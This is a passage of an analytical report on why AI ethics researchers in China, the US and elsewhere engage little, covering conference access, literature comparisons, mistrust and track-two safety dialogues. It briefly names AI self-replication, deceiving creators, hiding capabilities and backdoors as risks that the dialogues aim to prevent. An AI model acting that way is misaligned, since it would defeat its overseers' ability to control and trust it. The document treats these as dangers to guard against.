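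Remote attendance requires no visa. NeurIPS lists a virtual-only pass for 2026 but expects each paper's designated author to present in person. SIGDIAL requires presenters to get permission to present remotely and charges them the same fee as for attending. These rules keep the physical meeting from losing too many speakers, but they also disadvantage people who cannot travel.

Remote participants can hear a talk and perhaps ask a question, but they are unlikely to join a conversation over dinner, so they miss the personal contact that seemed to matter for citations in chemistry. Being in the same building doesn't ensure such contact either, given the separate groups Zhao and colleagues described. For someone who can't travel, a well-run online discussion with named respondents could produce more engagement than a week at a conference spent with people from their own country.

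### Whether satellite sites mix people

Satellite sites let researchers take part in an international conference closer to home. IJCAI held its 2025 meeting in Montreal from 16 to 22 August and a satellite event in Guangzhou from 29 to 31 August, which Chinese authors could attend without a visa. *Proceedings of the Thirty-Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which includes a section on ethics, trust and fairness, brings together papers from both meetings, though their authors may never have met.

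With a week between the two meetings, anyone with enough time and money could attend both. Probably few people did, though IJCAI doesn't seem to have published attendance by site. The Guangzhou meeting could have brought foreign researchers to China as well as sparing Chinese researchers a trip. Without knowing who came, we can't tell whether it was international or mainly local.

NeurIPS 2026 will be held in Sydney from 6 to 12 December and in both Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. Anyone who attends one site in full will miss much of the others. Chinese citizens need a visa for all three. Live discussion between the sites is also awkward, since 9 a.m. in Sydney is 5 p.m. in Atlanta and 11 p.m. in Paris, both on the previous day.

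The organisers also needed several sites because the conference is so large. The 2025 meeting had roughly 25,000 attendees, according to KrASIA, and used satellite sites in Mexico City and Copenhagen. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) guaranteed one place per accepted paper, at the site assigned to it. The organisers tried to follow authors' preferences, and if a site was full, they planned to draw lots, with some allowance for need. Nobody could change the presenter or the location afterwards.

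Assigning sites by preference makes sense when many authors can enter only some of the countries, but it also lets research communities separate. All but a handful of the 102 workshops got their organisers' first choice, which put 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. The invited talks also differ by site. NeurIPS (2026) announced in its October newsletter that Atlanta's speakers would address AI's effects on communities and energy systems, while Sydney's would concentrate on scientific discovery and industrial uses. A Chinese researcher who chooses Sydney to avoid needing an American visa will therefore miss the chance to question the Atlanta speakers in person.

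Whether satellite sites increase contact depends on how many people could otherwise have attended a single-site conference. Suppose 100 Chinese and 100 American researchers want to go to a conference. If it is held only in the United States, all the Americans attend but only 40 of the Chinese get visas, so 4,000 pairs of Chinese and American researchers could meet (40 × 100).

Now suppose the conference adds a site in China, and everyone can attend somewhere. The Chinese site draws 90 Chinese and 20 American researchers, and the other 10 Chinese and 80 American researchers go to the American site. That allows 2,600 possible meetings between the two groups (90 × 20 + 10 × 80), about a third fewer than before, even though attendance has risen from 140 to 200. But if only 20 Chinese researchers could have entered the United States, the single site would have allowed 2,000 such meetings, and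 adding the Chinese site would have increased the number.

The numbers are invented, and people at a large conference meet only a tiny fraction of the other attendees. But total attendance can't show whether satellite sites bring communities together. Organisers would need to publish how many people from each country attended each site, and preferably how many could not get a visa for their first-choice site.

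Conference organisers could make it more likely that researchers from different countries meet. Holding the main conference and its satellite one after the other, as IJCAI did, lets speakers and committee members travel to both. Travel grants could pay for American ethicists to attend a satellite in Asia, as well as helping Asian researchers reach the main site. IJCAI's organisers are considering programme changes to help more Chinese participants attend the 2027 meeting in Kyoto, but have not decided what the changes will be. If they add another event in China, foreign speakers and discussants will need a reason to go there too.

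## Different questions, assumed conflicts of value, and mistrust

Researchers who can read each other's work and attend the same conferences may still see little reason to talk, because they study different problems, hold different values, or wrongly believe that their values differ. People often attribute all three to "culture", but each calls for a different response. Researchers with unrelated problems may have no need to talk, those whose values do differ need to argue about them, and those who are mistaken about each other's values need better information.

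### What researchers in China and the EU write about

In *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, Jiang (2025) compared 1,442 journal articles from 2015 to 2024. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 844 of them in Chinese, and researchers at EU institutions wrote the other 598 in English. Jiang found the Chinese articles in the database CNKI and the English ones in Web of Science, then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, whether each article discussed each of 29 topics.

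| | Common in both | More common in China | More common in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Human autonomy, privacy | Security, loss of control over AI | Transparency, fairness, inclusivity |
| Remedies | Ethical standards, responsible use | Legislation | Human oversight, ethical product design |
| People and institutions | Governments, the general public | Scholars, companies | International organisations |

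The two literatures overlap considerably. They also seem to be converging in some respects, since Chinese articles from 2020 onwards discussed privacy, fairness and transparency more often than earlier ones did.

The differences are less certain. Jiang coded 78 articles by hand to check the model, which met the chosen standard of accuracy in 73% of the comparisons. It did badly on three topics, including environmental harm, and Jiang dropped them. The model also tended to answer yes when an article only touched on a topic, so the results are a better measure of how many articles mention fairness than of how much their authors care about it. Jiang's correction for such errors sets a topic's figures to zero if the model was wrong more than half the time and otherwise leaves them unchanged, so it can't remove ordinary overcounting.

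The mix of disciplines could also produce some of the differences. Social scientists wrote 84% of the Chinese articles but only 45% of the European ones. If 80% of social scientists and 50% of scientists and engineers in both regions discussed legislation, it would still appear in 75% of the Chinese articles and 64% of the European ones. Jiang also plots the disciplines separately, but the main comparison doesn't adjust for the mix. Only 23 of the European articles date from before 2020, which is too few to show how European interests have changed.

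Jiang attributes the Chinese interest in legislation to a "utopian" trust in government, and the European interest in human oversight to a "dystopian" fear of state abuse, but doesn't test either explanation. A simpler one is that scholars tend to write about the rules their own government is drafting, whatever their philosophical tradition. China was writing new laws on personal data and algorithms during this period, while the EU's guidelines and its AI Act both call for human oversight.

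### Whom Chinese scholars criticise

In a smaller study, *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, Zhu (2022) relied on human readers to analyse 262 articles from Chinese social science journals, nearly all published in 2019 and 2020. Privacy came up in 99 of them, equality in 95, and threats to human agency in 88. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people in China don't care about privacy, at least among scholars. Zhu concludes that Chinese scholars mostly share the worries of their colleagues abroad.

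Some of this agreement may come from scholars reading the same documents. Of the 110 articles that cited ethical guidelines, more than half cited European ones, such as the EU's data protection law. Chinese scholars did prefer binding rules to voluntary ones. 69 articles proposed legislation, while 52 proposed ethical principles. Only 23 proposed international cooperation.

Zhu also reports that only seven articles had an author from the natural sciences, engineering or mathematics, and infers that these researchers are missing from the Chinese debate. But Zhu searched only journals in the social science index. Jiang also searched the Chinese science index and found 139 articles there. Zhu's count is therefore low partly because of where Chinese computer scientists publish.

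The more striking difference is in whom the articles criticise. Fewer than half gave a real example of unethical AI, and the examples were mostly foreign. Google appeared in 41 articles, Facebook in 32 and Microsoft in 21, compared with eight for ByteDance, seven for Momo and five for Baidu. Fame explains part of this, since 28 articles mentioned AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, which is not an example of unethical AI. But China had well-known cases of its own, including brainwave-reading headbands for schoolchildren and its first lawsuit over facial recognition. The articles also said very little about the government's facial recognition systems or social credit, a set of schemes for rating and penalising people and companies.

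Zhu suggests that scholars may avoid domestic cases to stay out of trouble, or that journals may reject articles that discuss them. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, wrote in an article that was later censored that neither the public nor the government much welcomes intellectuals who criticise society's problems. The published articles can't show whether their authors approve of state surveillance, have no interest in it, or object to it privately.

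Word choice can also mislead foreign readers. Chinese scholars discussed surveillance as a matter of privacy and rarely used the word "freedom", even when describing how algorithms restrict what people see or learn. A search for Chinese articles on AI and freedom would miss most of that discussion.

### Whose lives the specialist conferences study

FAccT is narrow in a different way, in whose data its papers use. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined the 416 papers from the conference's first five years, 2018 to 2022. Of these, 128 used data about people whose country could be determined. In 84% of the 128, everyone was from Western countries, and in 63% everyone was from the United States. Only nine papers used exclusively non-Western data. At CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, a smaller share of papers, 76%, had only Western participants.

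FAccT authors often inherit this bias from the datasets they use. Of the 128 papers, 90 relied entirely on existing datasets. The most popular were Adult, drawn from an American national survey (23 papers), COMPAS, a set of American risk scores for criminal defendants (21), and a set of German credit records (13). Papers whose authors ran their own interviews or surveys covered a somewhat wider range of countries, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. A researcher in Jakarta who wants to compare a new fairness method with earlier ones will probably use the same American records as other researchers.

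Nobody appears to have repeated the count for FAccT since 2022, but a newer review of related work shows a similar concentration. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build or manage AI in companies. About 80% included participants in the United States, and only nine included anyone in Asia. The search used English keywords, so it probably missed studies in Chinese or Japanese journals. Still, the English-language literature contains very little about how engineers in Shenzhen or Bangalore deal with ethical problems.

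This concentration affects which harms researchers notice. Septiandri and colleagues give an example from earlier research on phones in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Phone makers assume that each phone has one user and that a screen lock protects that user's privacy. But women in these countries may find it socially unacceptable to refuse relatives who ask to use their phones. Private browsing or an easy way to delete things may protect them better than a lock. A privacy researcher who thinks only of companies and governments as intruders would miss this problem. Septiandri and colleagues also mention that Indian public bodies have adopted facial recognition despite its known errors with women and minorities, a subject that American test data can't fully address.

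Birhane and colleagues object to how the specialist conferences treat even American problems. About 40% of the papers they read didn't mention any effect of AI on people or groups, and another 31% mentioned unequal effects only in passing. In many papers, researchers tried to make COMPAS scores fairer without asking why American police arrest some groups more than others. Researchers anywhere can easily download the COMPAS data, but it doesn't include the history needed to interpret it.

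Some work from outside this tradition didn't fit the coding scheme that Birhane and colleagues used. One paper, on the ethics of China's social credit system, discussed what counts as good behaviour and whether material rewards undermine morality. They found it compelling but couldn't place it in their categories, which they had designed for unequal harm to particular groups, and they took this as a limit of their scheme. A reviewer who expects a paper on AI ethics to measure bias between groups may similarly judge such work to be off topic, even with no prejudice against its authors.

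Researchers at European and American institutions wrote both critiques, though Septiandri's team are originally from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy. They can count the people the conferences leave out, but scholars in Lagos, Dhaka or Bogotá are better placed to say what they would study instead, and some of their questions might not resemble FAccT papers.

### The argument that misunderstanding causes mistrust

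Differences of subject can't explain why researchers with a shared problem avoid one another. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues offered an explanation for this in their 2020 paper. They argue that misunderstandings do more to undermine trust between cultures, relative to fundamental disagreements, than people often suppose. The argument runs as follows:

1. Mistrust, especially between the United States and China, is one of the biggest barriers to cooperation on AI ethics.
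2. Political rivalry feeds this mistrust, and so does the belief that "Eastern" and "Western" values conflict irreconcilably.
3. Much of that belief comes from sweeping claims with little evidence behind them, or from mistakes about what people and governments in the other region do.
4. Correcting these mistakes would reduce mistrust and show more clearly where people really disagree.
5. People who do disagree can often still cooperate, because many matters need no common rule and they may accept the same rule for different reasons.

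The conclusion is modest. It doesn't say that misunderstanding matters more than disagreement, only that people underrate it.

The paper's evidence for the extent of the mistrust comes largely from a workshop its authors held in July 2019 with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. Several participants knew of, or had attended, meetings about the geopolitics of Chinese AI that excluded Chinese participants. At other meetings, speakers had asked what "should be done about China". These accounts are useful, but people who accept an invitation to a workshop on cross-cultural trust are probably more aware of the problem than most of their colleagues.

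The paper's best evidence concerns mistaken beliefs. Western writers often describe social credit as a single score for each of China's 1.4 billion people. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite several scholars who found a patchwork of separate schemes, in which financial institutions produced most of the scores. Many of the measures targeted fraud and local government corruption. Chinese scholars at the workshop also said that people in China tend to treat American life as typical of the whole West, and so overlook large differences between American and European privacy law.

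Other evidence in the paper supports less than it seems to. In 2019 Chinese authorities investigated 683 apps over their use of personal data and banned 100, which shows that the government restrains companies but is little evidence of limits on the government itself. The paper also notes that the *Beijing AI Principles* of 2019 endorse privacy, dignity, freedom and rights, much like Western documents. But Zeng Yi, who co-wrote the paper, had led the drafting of those principles. And as the paper acknowledges, two countries can endorse privacy and still disagree about what to do when it conflicts with security.

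The weakest step is the claim that correcting mistakes would reduce mistrust. The claim is plausible for social credit, which is commonly pictured as worse than it is. But accurate information can also make people more suspicious. An American who reads a careful account of how Chinese authorities have used AI to track Uyghurs, a Muslim minority, will probably not trust those authorities more. Familiarity doesn't automatically lead to cooperation, either. The Chinese scholars in Zhu's sample knew the European guidelines well, but few proposed working with anyone abroad.

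ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements will remain, for instance over the relationship between the individual and the state or how closely civilian and military research should mix. They mostly leave political power out of their analysis and call for more research on it.

### Talk of an AI race

The same paper treats talk of a race between the United States and China as a separate cause of mistrust. It quotes a senior American defence official who wrote in 2018 that other people talk about the threat from AI but "we want to be the threat". In 2019 a State Department official described competition with China as "a fight with a really different civilization". Politicians in both American parties have since come to use this language routinely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat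 China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

Such talk can make the other side's ethical statements look like propaganda, since a competitor determined to win has an incentive to profess good intentions. It can also make ordinary academic contact look like help for a rival, which discourages researchers who worry about their funding or reputation.

Not knowing the debates in other countries can also weaken ethicists' position at home. Gabbott reports in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that some privacy requirements for facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. An executive at the US Chamber of Commerce later made a similar argument against the privacy guidelines in the White House's draft AI Bill of Rights. Both arguments are more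 persuasive if the audience believes that Chinese companies face no rules, which Gabbott calls a common but false assumption. American ethicists who knew the Chinese debate over privacy would be better able to answer such arguments.

ÓhÉigeartaigh has since put more of the blame on the United States. He told Gabbott that if there was a race, it was between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". It adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted, even if it isn't racing now.

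This claim is easier to defend for superintelligence than for AI in general. China's 2017 development plan already described AI as a field of international competition. Nearly half of the security concerns that Zhu recorded in Chinese articles were about national security, including fears of an arms race and of foreign propaganda. Chinese scholars could see that the two countries were rivals without hearing it from American politicians, though American rhetoric may well have made their fears worse.

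No study seems to have measured whether talk of an AI race makes researchers less likely to read, cite or work with one another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that considerable academic cooperation between the two countries has continued even though their governments cooperate little. Gallo and colleagues traced the drift apart in citations and joint papers back to 2000, long before such talk became common, so it can't have started the drift.

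Rhetoric is also hard to separate from the policies that accompany it. Gabbott cites a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists in which more than 42% of those of Chinese descent in the United States felt that the government had racially profiled them. Investigations and visa rules could produce that feeling even if no politician ever mentioned an AI race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns. Such an instruction prevents meetings even between people who trust each other.

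### Real disagreement, political pressure and "culture" as an excuse

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues place much of their hope in academics, who can speak more freely than officials. They note that two scholars can work together even if each strongly criticises the other's government. But scholars who work on surveillance also need to be able to criticise their own governments. Zhu's findings suggest that Chinese scholars seldom do so in print, for whatever reason. An American might then mistake a Chinese colleague's silence for approval and conclude that they disagree about rights, when they differ only in what they can safely publish.

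Western researchers face pressure too, though more often from companies. About 20% of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed had an author from industry, and most of the team work at Microsoft. Industry researchers can get access to engineers that outsiders can't, but they may hesitate to embarrass an employer. Because both groups of researchers face pressure, their papers don't always reflect what they believe.

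Some conflicts remain even when everyone understands the facts, so better translation won't resolve them. China's principles endorse privacy and dignity, but Gabbott notes that its government falls far short of them when it uses surveillance technology against minorities. But a conflict with a government isn't necessarily a conflict with the scholars who live under it. American ethicists who condemn their own country's predictive policing would not expect a colleague in Beijing to hold them responsible for it.

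Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, is more pessimistic than the 2020 paper. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), he names cultural difference, geopolitics and human-centredness as obstacles to a shared global ethics of AI.

Coeckelbergh prefers to look for common ground between cultures through open dialogue, without deciding in advance what it must contain. He rejects human rights as an easy answer because Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, and societies that put the community first may give individual rights less weight. He also rejects the view that every culture has its own ethics, which would leave nobody able to criticise anyone else. He insists that the mere existence of cultural differences "should not be used as an excuse".

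Coeckelbergh doubts that this can work in the present political climate. Dialogue requires people to admit that their own view may be incomplete, while nationalists insist on borders and self-sufficiency. Governments can also use ethical language against their rivals, as when the United States and the EU invoke human rights in their competition with China. As a fallback, he suggests appealing to self-interest, as the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes did. States might accept minimal rules on AI because unrestrained competition would leave them all worse off. Even so, he thinks real success is unlikely without structural political change.

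This is a stronger objection to a global agreement between states than to contact between researchers. A philosopher in Vienna can respond to an article by a philosopher in Wuhan without waiting for nationalism to subside. But politics determines whether the philosopher in Wuhan can reply candidly, and whether either of them can turn an agreement into policy.

Views on human-centredness, the third of his obstacles, do not divide neatly between East and West. Coeckelbergh, a European philosopher, thinks AI ethics should also consider animals and ecosystems. Zeng Yi in Beijing likewise calls human-centred principles short-sighted, partly because they neglect humanity's relationship with nature. But Zhu found that some Chinese scholars argue that Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism all lead away from human-centredness, while others firmly defend it. On this question, the first group agrees more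 with Coeckelbergh than with the second.

Coeckelbergh himself sometimes draws this contrast, for example when he sets individual privacy in Europe against collective harmony in East Asia. But privacy was the most common concern in Zhu's Chinese sample. The philosophical traditions of China, Japan and Korea also differ considerably, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues point out, and it is unclear where India, Africa or Latin America would fit in the contrast.

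Researchers can also find agreement too easily. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, written at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Younas (2025) objects to treating culture as a fixed barrier and argues that people develop shared values by engaging with one another. Younas cites more than 100 sets of AI principles from around the world that repeatedly include fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. But this finding comes from an interpretive reading of keywords, and Younas acknowledges that "fairness" may mean equal rights in one tradition, social harmony in another and divine justice in a third. Many of the documents also echo one another, so they are poor evidence that different cultures reached the same conclusions independently.

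Zeng Yi's attempt to add "harmonious symbiosis" between humans and AI to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics shows how hard it can be to tell whether a disagreement is about wording or substance. According to Zhu, several Asian and African groups supported the proposal, but some government representatives would not accept the term "harmony" or the phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind". The final text instead uses "peaceful, just and interconnected societies", and elsewhere keeps a related idea about coexistence with nature. The phrase about a shared future is also a Chinese foreign policy slogan. The objectors may have disliked the idea, misunderstood it, or not wanted to endorse another government's slogan.

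### How to tell misunderstanding from disagreement

In 2020, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues called for research into the evidence for supposed differences in values. Large opinion surveys such as the World Values Survey cover the general public, whose views may differ from those of ethicists. Nobody seems to have run a suitable study of AI ethics researchers, but one wouldn't be difficult to design.

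Most importantly, a study should ask people both what they think and what they expect their foreign colleagues to think. The questions should describe concrete cases, because almost everyone endorses privacy in the abstract. For example, researchers could ask ethicists in the United States and China whether police may scan the faces in a crowd without a court order. The American ethicists would also estimate how many of the Chinese ethicists object. The table gives three invented results.

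| | Americans who object | Chinese who object | American estimate for the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly misunderstanding | 80% | 75% | 30% |
| Mostly disagreement | 80% | 35% | 35% |
| Some of each | 80% | 55% | 25% |

In the last row, the Americans believe they differ from their Chinese colleagues by 55 percentage points. The real difference is 25 points, so they overestimate it by 30. Chinese ethicists would also estimate the Americans' views, since their errors could be larger or smaller.

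A follow-up could test whether correcting such mistakes builds trust. A random half of the participants would read an accurate description of social credit or American privacy law, or see the other group's real answers. If they were then more willing than the rest to review a paper with a colleague from the other country, that would support the most doubtful step in the 2020 argument. If they understood the facts better but were no more willing, something other than misunderstanding was holding them back.

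Mistrust of the source needs a separate test, because people may discount an argument they understand and would otherwise accept. Reviewers could read the same abstract with either a Chinese or an American university named at the top. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used a similar design for AI. Participants were told that a new model came from either the United States or China, rated their trust in it, and then discussed a controversial topic with it over three rounds. The model's supposed origin did not affect how persuasive it was. This is mildly encouraging, but a reviewer judging a rival's paper has more at stake than a member of the public chatting with a machine.

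The hardest part would be getting honest answers about surveillance from people who could suffer for giving them. Promising anonymity helps, but not everyone will believe it. Survey researchers sometimes use a list instead. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, and everybody reports only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.3, about 50% agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has revealed their own answer. The method needs several hundred respondents for a reasonably precise result, which may be more than the number of willing specialists.

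The samples would also have to match by discipline, so that the study doesn't compare Chinese social scientists with American engineers. Researchers from both countries would also need to write the questions together. If Chinese scholars usually discuss surveillance as a privacy issue, a question about "freedom" could produce a difference entirely because of its wording.

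## Joint workshops and expert dialogues

Researchers can learn from a survey that they have misjudged their foreign colleagues, but in a meeting they can ask those colleagues why they think as they do. Much depends on what the organisers decide beforehand about who comes, what to discuss, what stays private, what to publish and whether anything continues afterwards. Each choice has a drawback. For example, people speak more freely in private, but nobody outside the room can cite or answer what they say.

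### Open workshops and standing centres

Open workshops at conferences are the easiest meetings to join. The organisers announce a topic, researchers submit short papers, and anyone registered for the conference can usually listen. NeurIPS has hosted such workshops on AI and culture, but nobody seems to have checked whether participants from different regions later cited or worked with one another. People still need money and a visa to attend, and a workshop paper may earn a Chinese computer scientist no credit.

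Some open conferences attract people from many more countries. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the 2026 meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). Those totals don't show how many came from each country, or whether researchers from different countries talked to each other.

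Researchers at a standing centre can keep working together between meetings. The China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance describes the 2020 paper by ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues as joint work by its members and institutions including Cambridge, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The paper came after the 2019 workshop on cross-cultural trust and is the clearest case in AI ethics of a meeting followed by a joint publication. But the workshop may not have caused the collaboration, since people who already work together are the most likely to organise one.

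The paper recommends exchange programmes that send researchers to foreign institutions. The evidence for long stays is better than for workshops, but it comes from Chinese chemists who trained in the United States. A doctorate takes years, so a three-month visit might do much less.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-documented joint meetings concern AI safety, the study of how to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control involving advanced AI. Many are track two dialogues, in which experts from rival states talk without representing their governments. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin at Tsinghua University started one series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists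 five meetings so far.

| Place | Date | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated safety research and spending |
| Beijing | March 2024 | "Red lines" that AI developers should not cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | AI systems that do not follow human intentions |
| London | April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

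*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records that the signatories at the first meeting asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The red lines agreed in Beijing include AI that copies itself without human help or deceives its creators. In London, the signatories warned that people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. Rivals can discuss this threat more easily because neither side has to accuse the other.

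The participants write these statements quickly. In Venice they worked on the text for the first half of the event and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In London they drafted and signed one in three days. Some contact continues between meetings. In March 2026, for instance, the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, took a delegation to Tsinghua for a seminar.

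### Singapore's research priorities

Singapore's government has tried a larger and slower process. In April 2025 it brought together over 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, and they agreed on research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, had participants from 13 countries and added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse.

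*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) began as a draft based on existing reports. The writers sent it to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants, and the group reached agreement through several rounds of revision in response to written and in-person comments. Contributors took part as individuals, so the text does not bind their employers.

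The contributors to this document include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The Huawei employee contributed two months after NeurIPS had apparently barred the company's papers. Tan Zhi Xuan, who had refused to review for NeurIPS during that dispute, also contributed. The list includes people from an Indian ministry and an Indian research group, but apparently nobody at a Latin American institution.

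The organisers left AI policy out of scope, which made agreement easier. Engineers in Shanghai and London can agree that tests should catch a model that hides its abilities, even if they disagree about who should be allowed to use it. The document covers some harms that ethicists study, such as fake nude images and chatbots that reinforce a vulnerable user's harmful beliefs. But its summary lists priorities in seven policy areas and not which to drop if money runs short, so researchers can endorse the list without giving up anything they care about.

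### Seven years of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a track two dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, with funding from the Minderoo Foundation. Participants described their methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025). By then they had held 11 rounds, meeting online during the pandemic and in third countries the rest of the time.

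The group published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on topics such as how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, considers them among the most useful things it produced. He argued that both sides have a reason to cut corners if each thinks the other is ignoring the dangers, and the memos showed that both understood them.

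Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution designed scenarios for the group, such as an AI-enabled weapon firing by accident. She left unclear which country had caused the accident so that nobody had to defend their own. When the group met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same team. When one side proposed a scenario, the other also learned what that side feared most.

The group also spent years on a shared glossary, which it published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on it, said the aim was partly to learn why the two sides defined terms such as "meaningful human control" differently. Writing a glossary this way is closer to scholarly engagement than signing a statement, because each side has to explain its reasoning.

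The participants also publicly discussed a disagreement. Ryan Hass of Brookings said the Chinese experts had been more sceptical about artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental work. Dong attributed this to a Chinese view of knowledge as built up through experience, and a Western belief in knowledge that goes beyond experience. She also noted that many Chinese companies concentrate on practical applications. This second explanation is easier to test, and would also fit any American company with the same focus.

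R. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at MIT, looked back on seven years of the dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said it is a product "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". In his view, its main value is that experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion on one subject, and can adopt or ignore whatever the experts propose. Hass added that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others a great deal.

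These are the organisers' own accounts, and there seems to be no outside evaluation. A writer for China-US Focus objects that most participants in such dialogues on AI come from foreign policy or the military, which draws attention away from the technology. IDAIS, by contrast, includes many computer scientists. Neither series was designed for ethicists, but ethicists could easily copy the exchange of memos. For example, before discussing the Duke videos, American and Chinese researchers could each write down when they think it is acceptable to film people in public.

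### Topics that rivals can safely discuss

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries already partly agree. They read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages, mostly government policies and company papers, and sorted 430 passages by risk and by proposed remedy. They called an overlap "strong" if nearly all the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" if it showed some shared understanding but also important differences, and "weak" if most of it showed different understandings or emphases. Two team members rated each topic separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

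They found strong overlap on the risks of unreliable systems and of users knowing too little about how a system works. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, among others. Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap.

The privacy result is odd because Zhu and Jiang both found that Chinese scholars often write about privacy. Siddiqui and colleagues studied government and company documents, which can differ from what scholars think. An agenda based on their results might leave out the subject that ethicists in different countries are most prepared to discuss. The documents are also dated, since the team collected them in April 2024 and relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that his successor has rescinded.

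*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues) examines which research a country could share with a rival without harming its own security, judging each area by four risks.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| The work makes AI more powerful everywhere | Training on human feedback makes models safer but also more useful |
| The rival gains more than its partner | A country that is behind learns from the leader's methods |
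| The work reveals other secrets | Studying AI cyberattacks may require details of a power grid |
| A partner can cause harm | Someone hides a backdoor in shared software |

By these criteria, they judged two areas less difficult than the others. One is verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system, such as whether a company trained a model on the dataset it says it used. The partners mostly confirm existing claims, so they are less likely to discover new abilities. The other is writing shared procedures, for instance for reporting accidents, because these usually record what both sides already know. They considered shared infrastructure and tests of dangerous abilities riskier, but did not advise avoiding either.

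Most questions in AI ethics would pass all four tests. Discussing consent in a public dataset, for example, would not reveal secrets or make a model more powerful. The danger is more often political, as when a Chinese scholar criticises police surveillance, and neither set of criteria covers that. An author at a Chinese institution might have pointed this out, but neither paper had one.

### What the government talks change for researchers

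On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China had launched a new AI dialogue. It is unclear whether the November round took place, since six days later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due. The plan announced in September, as reported in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), covers AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. It doesn't mention visas, sanctions or research exchanges, so the rules that keep researchers apart remain in place. The talks could still help indirectly by making contact with foreign colleagues look less suspicious and giving experts a reason to prepare proposals. The governments may need that preparation. Hass called their previous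 AI talks, in 2024, "shambolic" because each side arrived with different expectations.

### Whether meetings lead to engagement

Signing a joint statement counts as deciding something together, the highest of the four levels of engagement, but a person can sign one without having read or responded to anyone else's work. Later citations, joint papers, or changes in what researchers or companies do would be better evidence of engagement.

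In the Singapore document, Casper and Mindermann cite Bucknall and colleagues for the idea that some safety research serves rivals' mutual interests. The citation is weak evidence that the meeting brought this argument to new readers, because five of the paper's 22 authors also worked on the document. They include Mindermann, one of its lead writers, and Bengio, who was on the steering committee.

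The data on joint papers can't show an effect either. Bucknall and colleagues leave out 2023, the year of the first IDAIS meeting, and 2024 because the data were incomplete. They report that China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers in 2017, six years before that meeting. Most American safety papers in their data had no foreign co-author.

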